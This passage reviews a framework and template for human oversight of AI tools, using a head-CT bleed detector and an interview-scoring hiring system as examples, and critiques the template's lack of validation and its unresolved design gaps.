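In both the framework and the template, oversight is a loop: monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, and intervene. The loop can run at three levels. Filled in for AI that looks for bleeding and other problems in head CT scans, the template looks roughly like this:

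| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The radiologist reading the scan | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies |
| What they look for | AI results that conflict with the image or the patient's history | Clusters of overrides, changes in alert rates, unusual processing times | Audit findings, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose |
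| When | During each case | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Override the result, get a second opinion, alert other doctors | Retrain the model, redesign alerts, restrict or suspend its use | Require retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

Suppose an AI tool often mistakes the after-effects of brain surgery for bleeding. A radiologist corrects the result for one patient and reports the error. The safety team notices that a cluster of similar reports all involve patients who recently had surgery, and stops the tool's use for that group. The radiologist could protect her own patient, but without this second level of oversight, the tool would make the same mistake with the next one.

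According to the framework, monitoring also succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. If the software records a low confidence score but never displays it, the information is unavailable to the radiologist. If the score appears in small grey type, she may not notice it. If she sees "60%" and finds it reassuring, she has probably misinterpreted it. Each problem needs a different solution, so distinguishing them helps a designer more than a general demand for transparency.

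Intervention also requires that the overseer be able to act and that the action be feasible in the situation. For example, a radiologist may have the authority to ask for a second opinion but have no colleague available at three in the morning.

The hiring example includes a particularly concrete design. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant. Poor sound can lead to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A warning tool therefore shows the hiring manager the sound quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words. If these give her reason to distrust an applicant's score, she can ignore it and assess the applicant herself.

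Completing the template for hiring also showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. It is better to find this on paper than after an unfair rejection.

However, the researchers developed the template and then completed it themselves, in small teams with expertise in each field. They did not compare designers who used it with designers who did not, or measure whether it reduced harm. Kuehnert and colleagues' standard requires so little that these four examples would probably count as validation.

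The framework is also not entirely consistent. Its general definition of compliance oversight includes monitoring the task in real time, but the head-scan example relies on scheduled audits and incident reports. A hospital would have to decide which it needed. Continuous checks might catch the use of the tool on unapproved patients sooner, but they would need funding.

Much of the design work remains. The template includes a question about the rules overseers follow when they decide, and the head-scan version lets the radiologist decide whether to accept an AI result. That version lists time pressure and high workload as constraints but sets no limit on how many scans the radiologist should read per hour. It mentions changes in alert rates without saying how large a change should lead the hospital to suspend the tool.

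It also does not settle whether she should see the AI's result before or after she examines the scan. The meal experiment suggests that the order could affect how many bleeds she finds.

Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems with several interacting agents, and they suggest setting limits before deployment. The template does not specify which limits to set.

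The tool also decides which scans the radiologist should read first, which creates a further problem. If it misses a bleed, it may leave the scan near the bottom of her list. She can override the result once she opens the scan, but by then the patient may have waited for hours. The template lets radiologists reorder their cases and lets the safety team change the screening order more generally. But a radiologist needs some reason to move up a scan the AI has marked as normal, such as a call from the emergency department. A designer might add a maximum waiting time for every scan, whatever the AI found.
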